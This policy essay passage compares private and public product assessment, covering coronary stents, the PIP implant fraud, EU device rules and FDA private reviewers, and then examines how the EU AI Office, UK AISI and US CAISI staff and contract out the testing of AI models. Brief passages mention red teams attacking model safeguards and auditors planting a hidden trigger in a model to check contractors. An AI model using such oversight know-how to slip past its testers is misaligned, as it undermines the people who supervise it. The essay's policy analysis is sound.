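Stricter requirements delay some good devices by months or years, so more recalls in Europe would not by themselves show that its system was worse. Grennan and Town tried to weigh these delays against the benefits of stricter requirements for coronary stents, small tubes that hold a narrowed heart artery open. They used monthly data on the stents that American and European hospitals bought from 2004 to 2013.

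European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But doctors knew much less about many of the European stents. Only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, with an average of 280 patients, compared with 85% of FDA-approved stents, with an average of 1,313 patients.

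Grennan and Town looked at how European hospitals used stents that were in American trials, to find out whether doctors valued the extra information. Use of these stents became steadier and rose over time, which suggests that doctors were learning from the trials and growing more confident. Use of stents without American trials showed neither pattern.

Grennan and Town then built an economic model of doctors' choices and the costs of testing. Their results suggest that the American requirements for stents were close to ideal and that Europe could have gained 3–7% in total benefits by requiring trials at least 16 months longer. Europe also relied partly on American evidence. If the FDA had required no more testing than Europe did, benefits in Europe would have been 6.4% lower.

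This is a good argument for demanding more evidence, but it doesn't show that a public agency must judge that evidence. A notified body could have insisted on the same trials if European law had required it to. Grennan and Town also could not compare different safety standards, since both systems required devices to be safe. In an article for LSE, they warned against extending their results too readily beyond stents.

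The stent study's findings on monitoring matter for any product that changes quickly. European hospitals learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because nobody systematically linked each stent to the patient's later outcomes. The estimated gain in the study's model is 15–18% in the extreme case where everyday use teaches doctors as much as a trial at no extra cost. A regulator that wants to let products onto the market early therefore has to pay for good monitoring, or it will lose the information that trials would have provided.

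### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, saved money by filling many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Criminal investigators dated the start of the fraud to October 2002. About 30,000 women in France had PIP implants, and by 2018 surgeons had removed them from more than 18,000, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP : la Cour de cassation ordonne un nouveau procès*.

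PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and approved the implant's design in 2004, after the EU had moved breast implants into the highest risk class. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen count eight TÜV visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, all of which PIP knew about in advance. TÜV never examined an implant. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks up to January 2010, none of which found a breach.

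PIP's purchasing records contained the clue. PIP hid its purchases of industrial gel, but it did not fake any purchases of the approved gel. In 2004 it bought no approved gel, yet made about 20,000 of the implants that should have contained it. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, noted in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) that TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits.

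The court accepted that the mismatch should have led TÜV to make an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking the supplier of the approved gel by phone how much PIP had bought would also have raised the alarm.

France's health products agency found the wrong gel during a two-day inspection in March 2010, after receiving information about possible problems in 2009. But a German appeal court pointed out that PIP had fooled the French authorities for years too. In May 2000, the FDA had refused to let PIP sell its silicone implants in the United States. Accounts differ on whether the refusal was related to industrial gel, and it cannot have been if the fraud began in 2002. The case is therefore weak evidence that a public agency would have caught PIP sooner.

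### Was TÜV liable?

PIP went bankrupt in 2010, so many of the women sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt from Germany, claimed €40,000. Her case reached the EU's highest court, the CJEU, which ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But they had to act once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left the question of when they owed patients damages to national law.

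This rule gives assessors an incentive not to inspect the devices or the accounts, because doing so could turn up evidence that would oblige them to do more. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that a certifier could discover this kind of fraud through announced visits alone. They add that certification was never meant to detect fraud and depends largely on companies being willing to follow the rules. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017 because it saw no evidence that TÜV knew or should have known about the fraud before she received her implants.

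French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015, and the Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). The Paris court ruled against TÜV in May 2021.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld TÜV's liability in the Paris case and in a separate one involving more than 8,000 parties. It sent parts of both back to lower courts, mainly to settle when TÜV should have noticed the fraud. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the court also criticised TÜV's French subsidiary, whose auditors carried out many of the checks. The auditors had played down the problems they found, recommended keeping the certificate and grown closer to PIP over time. Women outside the EU could also claim damages, because the CE mark had given them confidence in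 the implants.

The Cour de cassation issued two more rulings on the certifier's liability in 2024, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. In January of that year, Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reported that a court had ordered TÜV to compensate 605 of 1,319 women, or a little over €16,000 each. By then, almost 14 years had passed since the inspection that exposed PIP. The threat of such payments may make certifiers more careful, but German and French courts disagreed about the same company's work, so a certifier could not easily predict what it would be liable for.

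### Stricter rules, then a queue

The EU replaced the old directive with Regulation 2017/745, which requires more clinical evidence for high-risk devices. Notified bodies must now visit each manufacturer of riskier devices unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. They also had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states assessed them alongside the national authority. Fewer organisations were designated than under the old directive.

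The new rules gave notified bodies more work while reducing their number. Lawmakers postponed the deadlines several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* explains that lawmakers wanted to avoid device shortages. The delays let devices with certificates from the old, weaker system stay on the market longer.

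Private audits spare a government from hiring more staff, but Europe's experience suggests that the industry can take many years to build up enough assessors. A notified body must compete with manufacturers for engineers and clinicians, and it cannot start work until the authorities approve it. Strict supervision makes this wait longer, at least at first.

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Its own evaluation had found unnecessary costs, bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026). The proposal would set time limits for notified bodies' assessments (Baker McKenzie, *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). It would also accept more kinds of clinical data, change the fixed validity period of certificates and move some devices to a lower risk class.

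The European Commission's proposal would expand the role of the EMA, which assesses drugs but has had only a small role in devices. The agency would help national authorities coordinate, give companies scientific and regulatory advice, and monitor shortages, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) indicates that the agency would also support the expert panels that advise on devices. Private notified bodies would still issue the certificates, though the European Parliament's summary mentions stronger oversight of them.

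Under a time limit, notified bodies could face the same pressure as FDA drug reviewers, and a slow one may also lose its client. In *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (March 2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected the proposal to be adopted by the summer, which was optimistic for a 170-page text. In May, Parliament and the member states rejected one part of it, the Commission's plan to exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act. Devices remain fully covered by the Act, according to Gleiss Lutz.

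### The FDA's own private reviewers

The United States has also tried private assessment, on a small scale. Under a programme Congress created in 1997, the FDA accredits private organisations to do the main review of some 510(k) applications, which are mostly for lower-risk devices. The reviewer gets the company to fix any gaps in the application, then sends the file to the FDA with a recommendation. The FDA can ask for more information before it makes the final decision. By law it has 30 days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for answers.

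Private reviewers submitted 212 applications to the FDA in the three years to September 2025, according to the agency's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report*. The process had ended for 194 of them, all of which the reviewers had recommended for clearance. The FDA cleared 170 and rejected five. Most of the remaining 19 were withdrawn.

All 194 of the reviewers' recommendations were favourable, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were lenient. Companies could correct their applications before the reviewer sent them on, and some with little chance of success may have given up earlier. The FDA's requests for more information are a better sign of the reviewers' quality. The FDA made 48 requests, about one for every four applications, so the reviewers quite often missed something it considered necessary. In Europe, the reviewer's recommendation would normally have been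 the final decision, and the five devices the FDA rejected might have gone on sale.

The FDA's second review has made the programme safer but less useful to companies. In the 2025 fiscal year, the median application took 103 days from reaching the private reviewer to the FDA's decision, including 26 days for the FDA's own review. Only two organisations completed at least five applications in any of the three years. A company has little reason to hire a private reviewer if the FDA will review the file again, which may be why the programme is still so small after almost three decades.

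### Which failures came from private assessment?

Many European devices had little clinical evidence behind them, mainly because the law did not require notified bodies to check whether, for example, a stent improved patients' health. Most manufacturers therefore had no need to run trials to find out. The FDA also clears devices on little evidence when the law allows it, as under the 510(k) route. A public agency would not have helped European patients much if it had applied the same standard.

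PIP is a more mixed case. The law allowed TÜV to announce its visits and never open an implant, and a public inspector who did only the required minimum might have missed the fraud too. But TÜV's auditors also overlooked a year without gel purchases and played down problems they had recorded, which the law did not require. Payment by PIP is a plausible reason for their leniency, though the rulings don't prove it. FAA managers, who received no money from Boeing, still sided with the company against their own specialists.

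Private assessment probably did more to cause the secrecy. A notified body that sees itself as working for the manufacturer will treat the evidence as its client's property, so outsiders cannot tell a careful assessor from a careless one. A legislature can correct this by requiring publication, as the EU has done with audits of large platforms.

Supervision was weak because nobody routinely repeated a notified body's work. TÜV renewed its approval of PIP's quality system in 2004 and 2007, during the fraud, and no authority independently tested the implants before either renewal. By contrast, the FDA checks every file in its programme. An AI regulator that rechecked only a random sample could still publish how often each auditor had missed something.

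AI auditors could also use the kind of cross-check that would have exposed PIP. They could compare a provider's computing bills with the training runs it had reported, and ask the cloud company to confirm the figures. To hide a training run, the provider would have to conceal the electricity and computing time as well as the model.

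## Can a government hire and keep the experts?

A public authority can catch what private assessors miss only if some of its staff could do the assessors' job. Britain has a team of more than 100 technical staff to study and test advanced AI. The European Commission has much stronger legal powers but less than half as many people to test models. The American government's testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. Money explains part of the difference, but hiring rules, location and politics matter too.

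### Three public testers

Besides the AI Office, the main government testers are the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The latest official staff count for the AI Office comes from Virkkunen's mid-2026 reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from about September 2025, gives the Office's budget and pay, and the total staff of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Most of the other British figures come from AISI's website and its job advert, *Misuse Red Team*. The American figures come from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for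 AI safety* (2026).

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | More than 140 (mid-2026) | About 250 (August 2025) | Unknown |
| Technical staff | Most of the 40 or so people in the safety unit (mid-2026) | More than 100 (undated) | Unknown |
| Budget | €46.5 million (2025, period unclear) | £66 million a year (undated), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year (November 2026) |
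| Advertised pay | About $55,000–120,000, lightly taxed (2025) | £65,000–145,000 (September 2026) | Unknown |
| Nationality | EU citizens only (2025) | Almost any for technical jobs (undated) | Unknown |
| Computing power | Unknown | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion (undated) | Unknown |
| Legal powers | Can demand information, test models and order changes; the Commission can fine (since August 2026) | None over companies (2026) | None over companies, which cooperate voluntarily (November 2026) |

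CAISI must be very small, because its $10 million budget would pay for only about 55 people even if it spent nothing on computing. That assumes a cost of about $180,000 per employee, as Elwell's estimate for the FAA implied. Britain's AISI has a budget about eight times as large, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

The gap may soon widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra £120 million for AISI but doesn't specify how many years the money covers. Spread over three years, it would raise AISI's yearly budget by about 60%.

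### How many people enforce the EU's rules?

Reports of the AI Office's staff numbers range from 36 to more than 140, partly because they count different things. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Virkkunen's reply gave more than 40 for the AI safety unit, and Uuk cites a New York Times article from late September that put it at about 40. All three figures are probably for the same unit. The figure of 36 might leave out some support staff, or people who had not yet started.

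The more than 140 staff are spread across the whole Office. The European Commission's *European AI Office*, which gives an older total of 125, lists six units. One handles safety, another handles regulation and compliance, and the other four work on robotics, innovation policy, health and AI for social good. Many of the 140 therefore have little to do with supervising advanced models.

McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, reported for the Associated Press on 31 July that the EU was expanding the Office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. This figure is the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, it would bring the Office to about 180 people and could nearly double the number who supervise models.

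McNeil doesn't say whether the Office had already hired the 38 or which unit they would join. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Office planned to recruit 53 people in November 2025. The 38 may be among those recruits, who were to help centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. But 38 is so close to 36 that it might just describe the existing team, which McNeil calls new. Either way, the safety unit still had only about 40 people in late September.

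Outside groups want a much larger team. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked for the same number in an open letter. A staff of 160 would be about four times the size of the present safety unit. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had already called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units.

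### How much testing could 24 people do?

The right number of staff depends on how many models the Office wants to test and how thoroughly. Suppose 24 people in the safety unit test models full time, while the others handle documents, legal questions and management. If each tester works 44 weeks a year, the team has 1,056 person-weeks for testing each year.

A light evaluation might take six people six weeks, or 36 person-weeks. A deep evaluation might put 12 people on each of five risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for four weeks. That comes to 240 person-weeks.

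| Testers | Person-weeks a year | Light evaluations a year | Or deep evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 792 | 22 | 3 |
| 24 | 1,056 | 29 | 4 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 122 | 18 |

The team of 24 could also do a mix, such as two deep evaluations and 16 light ones. The Office sent questions to more than 30 companies in August, and a light evaluation of one model from each would take the team more than a year. Many of those companies probably don't make models with systemic risk, but the ones that do may release several a year.

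The yearly totals don't show how many testers an authority needs at the same time. To finish a deep evaluation in four weeks, it needs 60. A team of 24 can cover only two of the five risks at once, so it would need 12 weeks, and the provider might have replaced the model by then. Even the light evaluation takes much longer than the eleven days that evaluators had with Kimi K3.

If the authority lost six people, it would do seven fewer light evaluations a year, or one fewer deep one, until it had hired and trained replacements (top row of the table). In practice the loss could be worse, because testers aren't interchangeable. If the only specialist in biological weapons leaves, an expert on cyberattacks can't take over, and testing for biological risks may stop even though the team has hundreds of person-weeks left.

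### Why hiring in Brussels is slow

The Commission pays well by most standards, especially since its staff pay little tax. But Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, told Transformer that rigid pay scales make it hard for the Commission to attract people from the private sector.

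The citizenship rule further reduces the number of candidates. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, says very few EU nationals have the right skills. Many of them have moved to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London, Paris and Amsterdam to Brussels. The Commission also faces pressure to balance its staff among 27 nationalities, although Baneth thinks this is a political wish rather than a formal rule.

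The hiring process takes several months, and Uuk told Transformer that some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which donates to Transformer's publisher.) In September 2025 the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, who was supposed to evaluate general-purpose models. Applications for the adviser job had closed in December 2024.

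The Office has nevertheless recruited some strong candidates. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. But it struggles to find dozens of such people quickly, because each candidate must be an EU citizen willing to live in Brussels, wait for months and earn far less than a company would pay.

### Why Britain grew faster

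The AI Security Institute (AISI) reached about 250 staff in its first two years. According to its careers page, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its main office is in London, where many European AI experts live. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy.

AISI also gets around the civil service's pay scales by adding a "technical allowance" to base pay. At the top level in the September advert, the £145,000 salary consists of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 allowance. AISI calculates its pension contribution, about 29%, on the base pay alone.

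Even so, Britain probably pulled ahead of the EU less because of pay than because AISI had a wider choice of candidates and early funding of £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. EU staff pay so little tax that the gap in take-home pay is smaller than the gap in advertised salaries, and neither employer comes close to matching what the AI companies pay.

The jobs are also different. AISI's researchers attack new models, choose many of their own projects and can publish the results. The AI Office has more than 100 legal responsibilities. People who like breaking models' safeguards may not want to spend months exchanging documents with a provider's lawyers. Even if the EU copied all of AISI's hiring rules, it would probably recruit more slowly than AISI.

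Open hiring has limits too, because some AISI jobs require security vetting. The lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK and the highest usually requires ten, so a foreign expert may have to wait before working on the most sensitive tests.

### Who has left?

There is much less evidence on departures than on recruitment. None of the three bodies appears to publish a turnover rate, so the known departures are mostly of senior people.

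At least two AI Office staff moved to AISI in 2025, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer found. They left for another government tester rather than an AI company, so the Office might be able to keep more of its staff without paying $1 million salaries. Two cases are too few to show how common such moves are.

AISI has also lost well-known people. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist, and the Oxford professor Yarin Gal as a former research director. In September, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, until then AISI's chief technology officer, would also advise the government's AI taskforce. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is from AISI's new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who followed an interim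 director. Leung hasn't left, and a large team can survive changes in leadership, but AISI still has to replace Irving's knowledge of how advanced models work.

The new British government added to the upheaval by breaking up AISI's department. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that a new department would take 12 months to settle, or about three generations of advanced models. The £120 million that the Treasury announced in October suggests that AISI kept its political support.

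CAISI has had the most trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lost the job in April, less than a week after his appointment. Сизов (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* that officials pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Trump administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of CAISI's parent institute was still standing in as director.

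CAISI may also lose some of its remaining leaders. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information, the administration planned in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official said the plan was meant to fix poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The three would still work on AI, but a centre with so little money can't easily spare senior people.

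If Burns did lose his job because of his past employer, other candidates from AI companies will have noticed. Working at an AI company can bias a tester, but few people have worked on the most advanced models anywhere else. AISI's senior staff have included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a government that refused to hire such people would have to rely mostly on academics.

### What might help?

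AISI offers special pay and grew from about 90 technical staff in August 2025 to more than 100, which is some evidence that special pay helps. But AISI also has open nationality rules and quick procedures, so its growth doesn't show how much the pay contributed. Admitting citizens of other countries to technical jobs might help the EU more than raising salaries. Many European experts live in London and have British colleagues whom the Commission can't hire.

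Industry fees, which helped the FDA expand its drug review staff, would mainly help an authority that lacks money. AI providers could afford them. If each of 160 supervisors cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €24 million. Ten providers splitting that equally would pay €2.4 million each, less than the FDA charges to review one new drug. CAISI could use the money at once, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more support, according to ABC News. The AI Office would still have to find EU citizens willing to wait months to be hired.

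Secondments, in which an employer lends someone to the authority for a fixed period, let experts help without giving up their careers. AISI takes some people this way. The main drawback is that secondees take their knowledge with them when they leave, so an authority that relied on them would have to keep training new people. Universities are the obvious source of secondees for the AI Office. The European Medicines Agency borrows many people from national authorities, but the AI Office can't, and a secondee from an AI company would have a conflict of interest.

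Governments could also divide the testing among themselves, as AISI and CAISI did when they assessed Kimi K3 together. AISI also lets anyone use Inspect, the software it runs many of its evaluations on. The EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea belong to an international network that is developing common evaluation methods, Christoph notes. Virkkunen has called for national AI safety bodies to cooperate more closely. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already supports the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to Mythos, Pisonero Hernández reports.

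Governments can share testing methods more easily than results. A company that voluntarily lets AISI test its model may not want the findings to reach an EU regulator that can order changes. Partners can also withdraw, and CAISI has already stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. If every government used the same tests, they would all miss the same dangers.

Automation is the remedy most likely to increase the number of tests quickly. AISI's red team, which tries to defeat models' safeguards, already develops ways to automate its attacks with language models. If software halved the work in a light evaluation, the 24 testers in the example could do 58 a year instead of 29.

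If testing were automated, people would still have to design the tests, supervise the dangerous ones and judge whether a high score means real danger. These tasks require the scarcest skills. Automation might therefore let an authority manage with fewer engineers, but the authority would still need someone who understands how to make a biological weapon.

### Would private auditors have the same problem?

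Private auditors need the same experts as governments do to run the tests. An evaluator who can find a model's hidden cyber ability for AISI could do it just as well for METR or an accounting firm. A law that made audits compulsory would immediately increase demand for these experts, but supply would grow only as fast as universities and employers could train them.

Private firms would probably win much of the competition for experts. They can pay market salaries and charge the provider for them, hire people of any nationality, and create new posts without a parliament's approval. Some of their recruits would come from governments, so mandatory audits could make it harder for public testers to keep their staff, at least for the first few years. Later, some auditors might move into government, as lawyers in private practice often do.

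Accountants, lawyers and security specialists can do the parts of an audit that don't involve testing a model. There are far more of them than there are people who can test models, so this part of auditing could expand quickly.

A regulator that left all testing to private firms would still need some experts of its own. Without technical staff, it might not notice if AI auditors avoided the hardest judgements, as some platform auditors did. In the example above, repeating ten light evaluations a year would take about a third of the team's time. The 24 testers could check many more private evaluations than they could carry out themselves, if they were good enough to recognise a weak test.

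## Does contracting out the tests solve the problem?

The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, and it has already put out contracts worth about €9 million for building tests and assessing risks. Contracting gives it access to people it can't hire. But some contractors also work with AI companies, and the Commission's AI Office still needs enough in-house expertise to direct their work and judge the results.

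### Three ways to appoint an expert

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which also sets the European Commission's terms for access to models, gives the Commission three routes for choosing experts. Under one, it can issue a public call and put experts who meet its criteria on a standing list. It can later choose from the list without another selection procedure, which would save time in an emergency. According to the Commission, the AI Office already has a Network of Evaluators, which people and organisations could join at workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. Its members are obvious candidates for a standing list, although the network isn't one itself.

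The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel without a call. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets renewable two-year terms for members and requires them to publish declarations of interest. They may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Up to a fifth can come from outside the EU and its closest partners, such as Norway. A full panel of 60 could therefore include 12 people from countries like Britain and the United States, whose citizens the AI Office can't employ.

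The panel can supply good judgement but not much labour. Most members have university jobs, and they can't delegate their panel duties. A deep evaluation of five risks could occupy 60 people, as many as the panel may have in total, for four weeks.

Panel members may also have formed a view of a model before they test it. A member could vote to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model and then accept an appointment to evaluate it. The Commission must check whether the appointment would compromise the member's current work for the panel, and if so, give that work to someone else. But a member who has formally called a model dangerous may also find it awkward to report that it isn't, and the rule doesn't cover that problem.

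The remaining route is public procurement, in which organisations compete for a contract. It is slow, but it suits large jobs that need a whole team with its own equipment.

### How independent must the expert be?

The AI Act requires these experts to be independent of every AI provider, not just the one whose model they evaluate. To assess this, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also look at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

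A contract with an AI developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. If an evaluator tested a model for OpenAI eight months ago, the Commission must consider this before appointing it to test a French company's model, but can still appoint it. The rule for large platforms is stricter: an auditor cannot audit a platform for which it has recently done related work. A softer rule makes sense when there are so few evaluators, but it makes the expert's independence depend on how carefully the Commission uses its discretion.

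The Commission must also consider whether it has appointed the expert before. The regulation doesn't specify whether this counts for or against the expert. Years of public work might show that an expert doesn't need the industry's money, or might make the expert dependent on the Commission.

The rules are weakest on what experts do after their appointment ends. Experts must remain independent throughout the appointment, but unlike platform auditors, they can then work for the provider they evaluated without a waiting period. Stricter rules apply to outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's confidential files on a provider's behalf. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

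A provider can send the Commission "reasoned observations" about an expert's independence or qualifications, but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard stops a reluctant provider from delaying a test by objecting to the testers, but it could also defeat a reasonable complaint, such as a company's objection that a competitor's regular consultant is about to examine its source code.

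### What the Commission has bought

In spring 2025 the AI Office announced that it would seek contractors to help it monitor compliance and assess risks. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total value at €9.08 million across six contracts. A Romanian listing of the formal call that July, licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), gives an estimate of €9.33 million.

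FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as it announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). The consulting firm Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks, or broader harms to society such as discrimination. It is unclear who won the lots on cyberattacks and loss of control, the two risks most relevant to the incidents of summer 2026.

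| Lot | Subject | Known winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio and SaferAI; subcontractors GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | Unknown |
| 3 | Loss of control | Unknown |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | Leader unknown; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford |
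| 6 | Software for testing models that act as agents | Unknown |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for the first five lots. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and which test results should cause concern. They then build new tests that are private to the Commission, adapt existing public tests, and write a standard procedure for using them. They also brief the Office on new models and incidents.

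In the first lot, SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biology tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write others to fill gaps. It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests. Without that comparison, the Office couldn't tell whether a model that got 60% of the questions right was better or worse than a trained virologist.

Even a well-staffed public tester buys some of its tests from outside suppliers. Contracts Finder (2025), a British government site, describes a contract through which the UK's AISI wanted to "massively increase the number of evaluations" it could use. Stotles, which tracks public contracts, values the contract at £2.3 million.

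The European contracts are small for the amount of work involved. They total €9.08 million over about three years, or roughly €3 million a year. That would pay for 20 people at €150,000 each, or about four for each of the five risks, if the Commission spent nothing on software or computing. Contracting wasn't especially fast either. The formal call came out in July 2025, and Technopolis had its first project meeting in January 2026.

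### Building a test and running an evaluation

Most of this work is preparation for evaluations. For example, SecureBio might write 200 questions about viruses that AI Office staff later use on a provider's model under Article 92. The Office, not SecureBio, would then have carried out the evaluation.

The contractors may also run some tests themselves. The tender includes complex evaluations on demand, such as attacks on a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. FAR.AI expects to give the Office assessments of frontier models. It could do some of this work with models that anyone can use. If it needed a provider's model weights, the Commission would have to use its Article 92 powers and appoint FAR.AI as an independent expert.

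Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis mentioned such an appointment when they announced their contracts, months before the Commission adopted the detailed rules on experts. Those rules apply to people who carry out evaluations. Contractors who only build the tests are subject to the ordinary procurement rules on conflicts of interest, even though a biased test can do as much damage as a biased evaluator.

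The Commission could also leave too much to one contractor. That contractor might describe the danger, write the test, suggest the score that should cause alarm, run the test and draft the report. Officials would still sign the final decision, but would mostly be approving the contractor's conclusions. Having one contractor write the test and another run it would help, as long as the Office decided for itself what the result meant.

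### One evaluator with two kinds of client

Like METR, SecureBio works with both AI companies and governments. It is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, and it works for the Commission and has a contract with the American government's CAISI. Apollo Research has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and is a partner of the UK's AISI, according to Longterm Wiki, an unsigned online reference.

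This overlap is partly an advantage, because evaluators who have worked with several companies know how the companies' models and safeguards differ and can tell the AI Office which kinds of access are realistic. An evaluator with no such experience would be more independent but might be easier to fool.

An evaluator's incentives depend on who hires it. Suppose a laboratory finds that a new model sometimes helps a beginner past a difficult step in growing a virus, but it's unclear how serious this is. If the provider hired the laboratory, a strong warning could delay the launch and cost the laboratory its next contract. The provider may also have negotiated a right to redact the report. If the Commission hired the laboratory, the provider could neither cancel the contract nor edit the findings, and the laboratory would have more to fear from missing a danger that somebody else later found.

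Public funding can bias evaluators too. A contractor paid to study risks gains if the AI Office stays worried about them, so it might exaggerate a borderline result. It might also go easy on a provider that could hire it later, because a single contract with a large AI company could easily be worth more than its share of the public money. An average lot is worth about €500,000 a year. If the six organisations in FAR.AI's group split that equally, each would get around €84,000, though the real shares will differ.

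The Commission could reduce this temptation by banning experts from working for a provider for a year after evaluating its model. A ban on working for any provider would be safer, but it would probably lead many of the best evaluators to turn down the Commission's work. Under the narrower ban, an evaluator would give up only one possible client.

Secret tests are harder to protect from this overlap. Evaluators who write questions for the Commission can't forget them when they next advise a provider. Even if they reveal nothing, they might suggest that the provider work on the weaknesses the Commission's test covers. Using different staff for the two clients would help, though a small nonprofit may have only one or two virologists.

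Hiring contractors doesn't create more experts either. When SecureBio's staff run tests for the Commission, they have less time for providers that need an external evaluator under the Code of Practice. A provider could then more easily claim that it couldn't find one.

### Can the AI Office judge what it buys?

The Office has some experience of testing. In July 2025, it and two other members of an international network of government testers ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its staff should be able to spot at least some weak cyber tests. But the safety unit has only roughly 40 people, including managers, to cover five risks, or about eight per risk if they divided their time equally. One resignation could leave the Office unable to question a contractor's work on biological weapons.

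The FDA found gaps in the work of private device reviewers, which suggests that such questions are necessary. Manufacturers hired those reviewers, so contractors working for the Commission may do better. Still, the FDA was able to find the gaps because its own staff regularly do the same kind of review.

Besides rerunning a random sample of the contractors' tests, the AI Office could have two contractors examine the same model separately. It could also give a contractor a model with a harmless hidden ability, such as answering in rhyme after a secret phrase, and see whether the contractor finds it.

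A public tester can also ask outsiders to check its methods. AISI awarded a contract worth about £64,000 for a review of how it assesses risks, according to Find a Tender, another British government site. The stated reason for awarding it without competition was that, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. Buyers sometimes give this reason for convenience, but it may also reflect how few people are qualified. If only one supplier can do a review, the buyer has nobody else to ask whether the review is any good.

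### Secrets and expiring contracts

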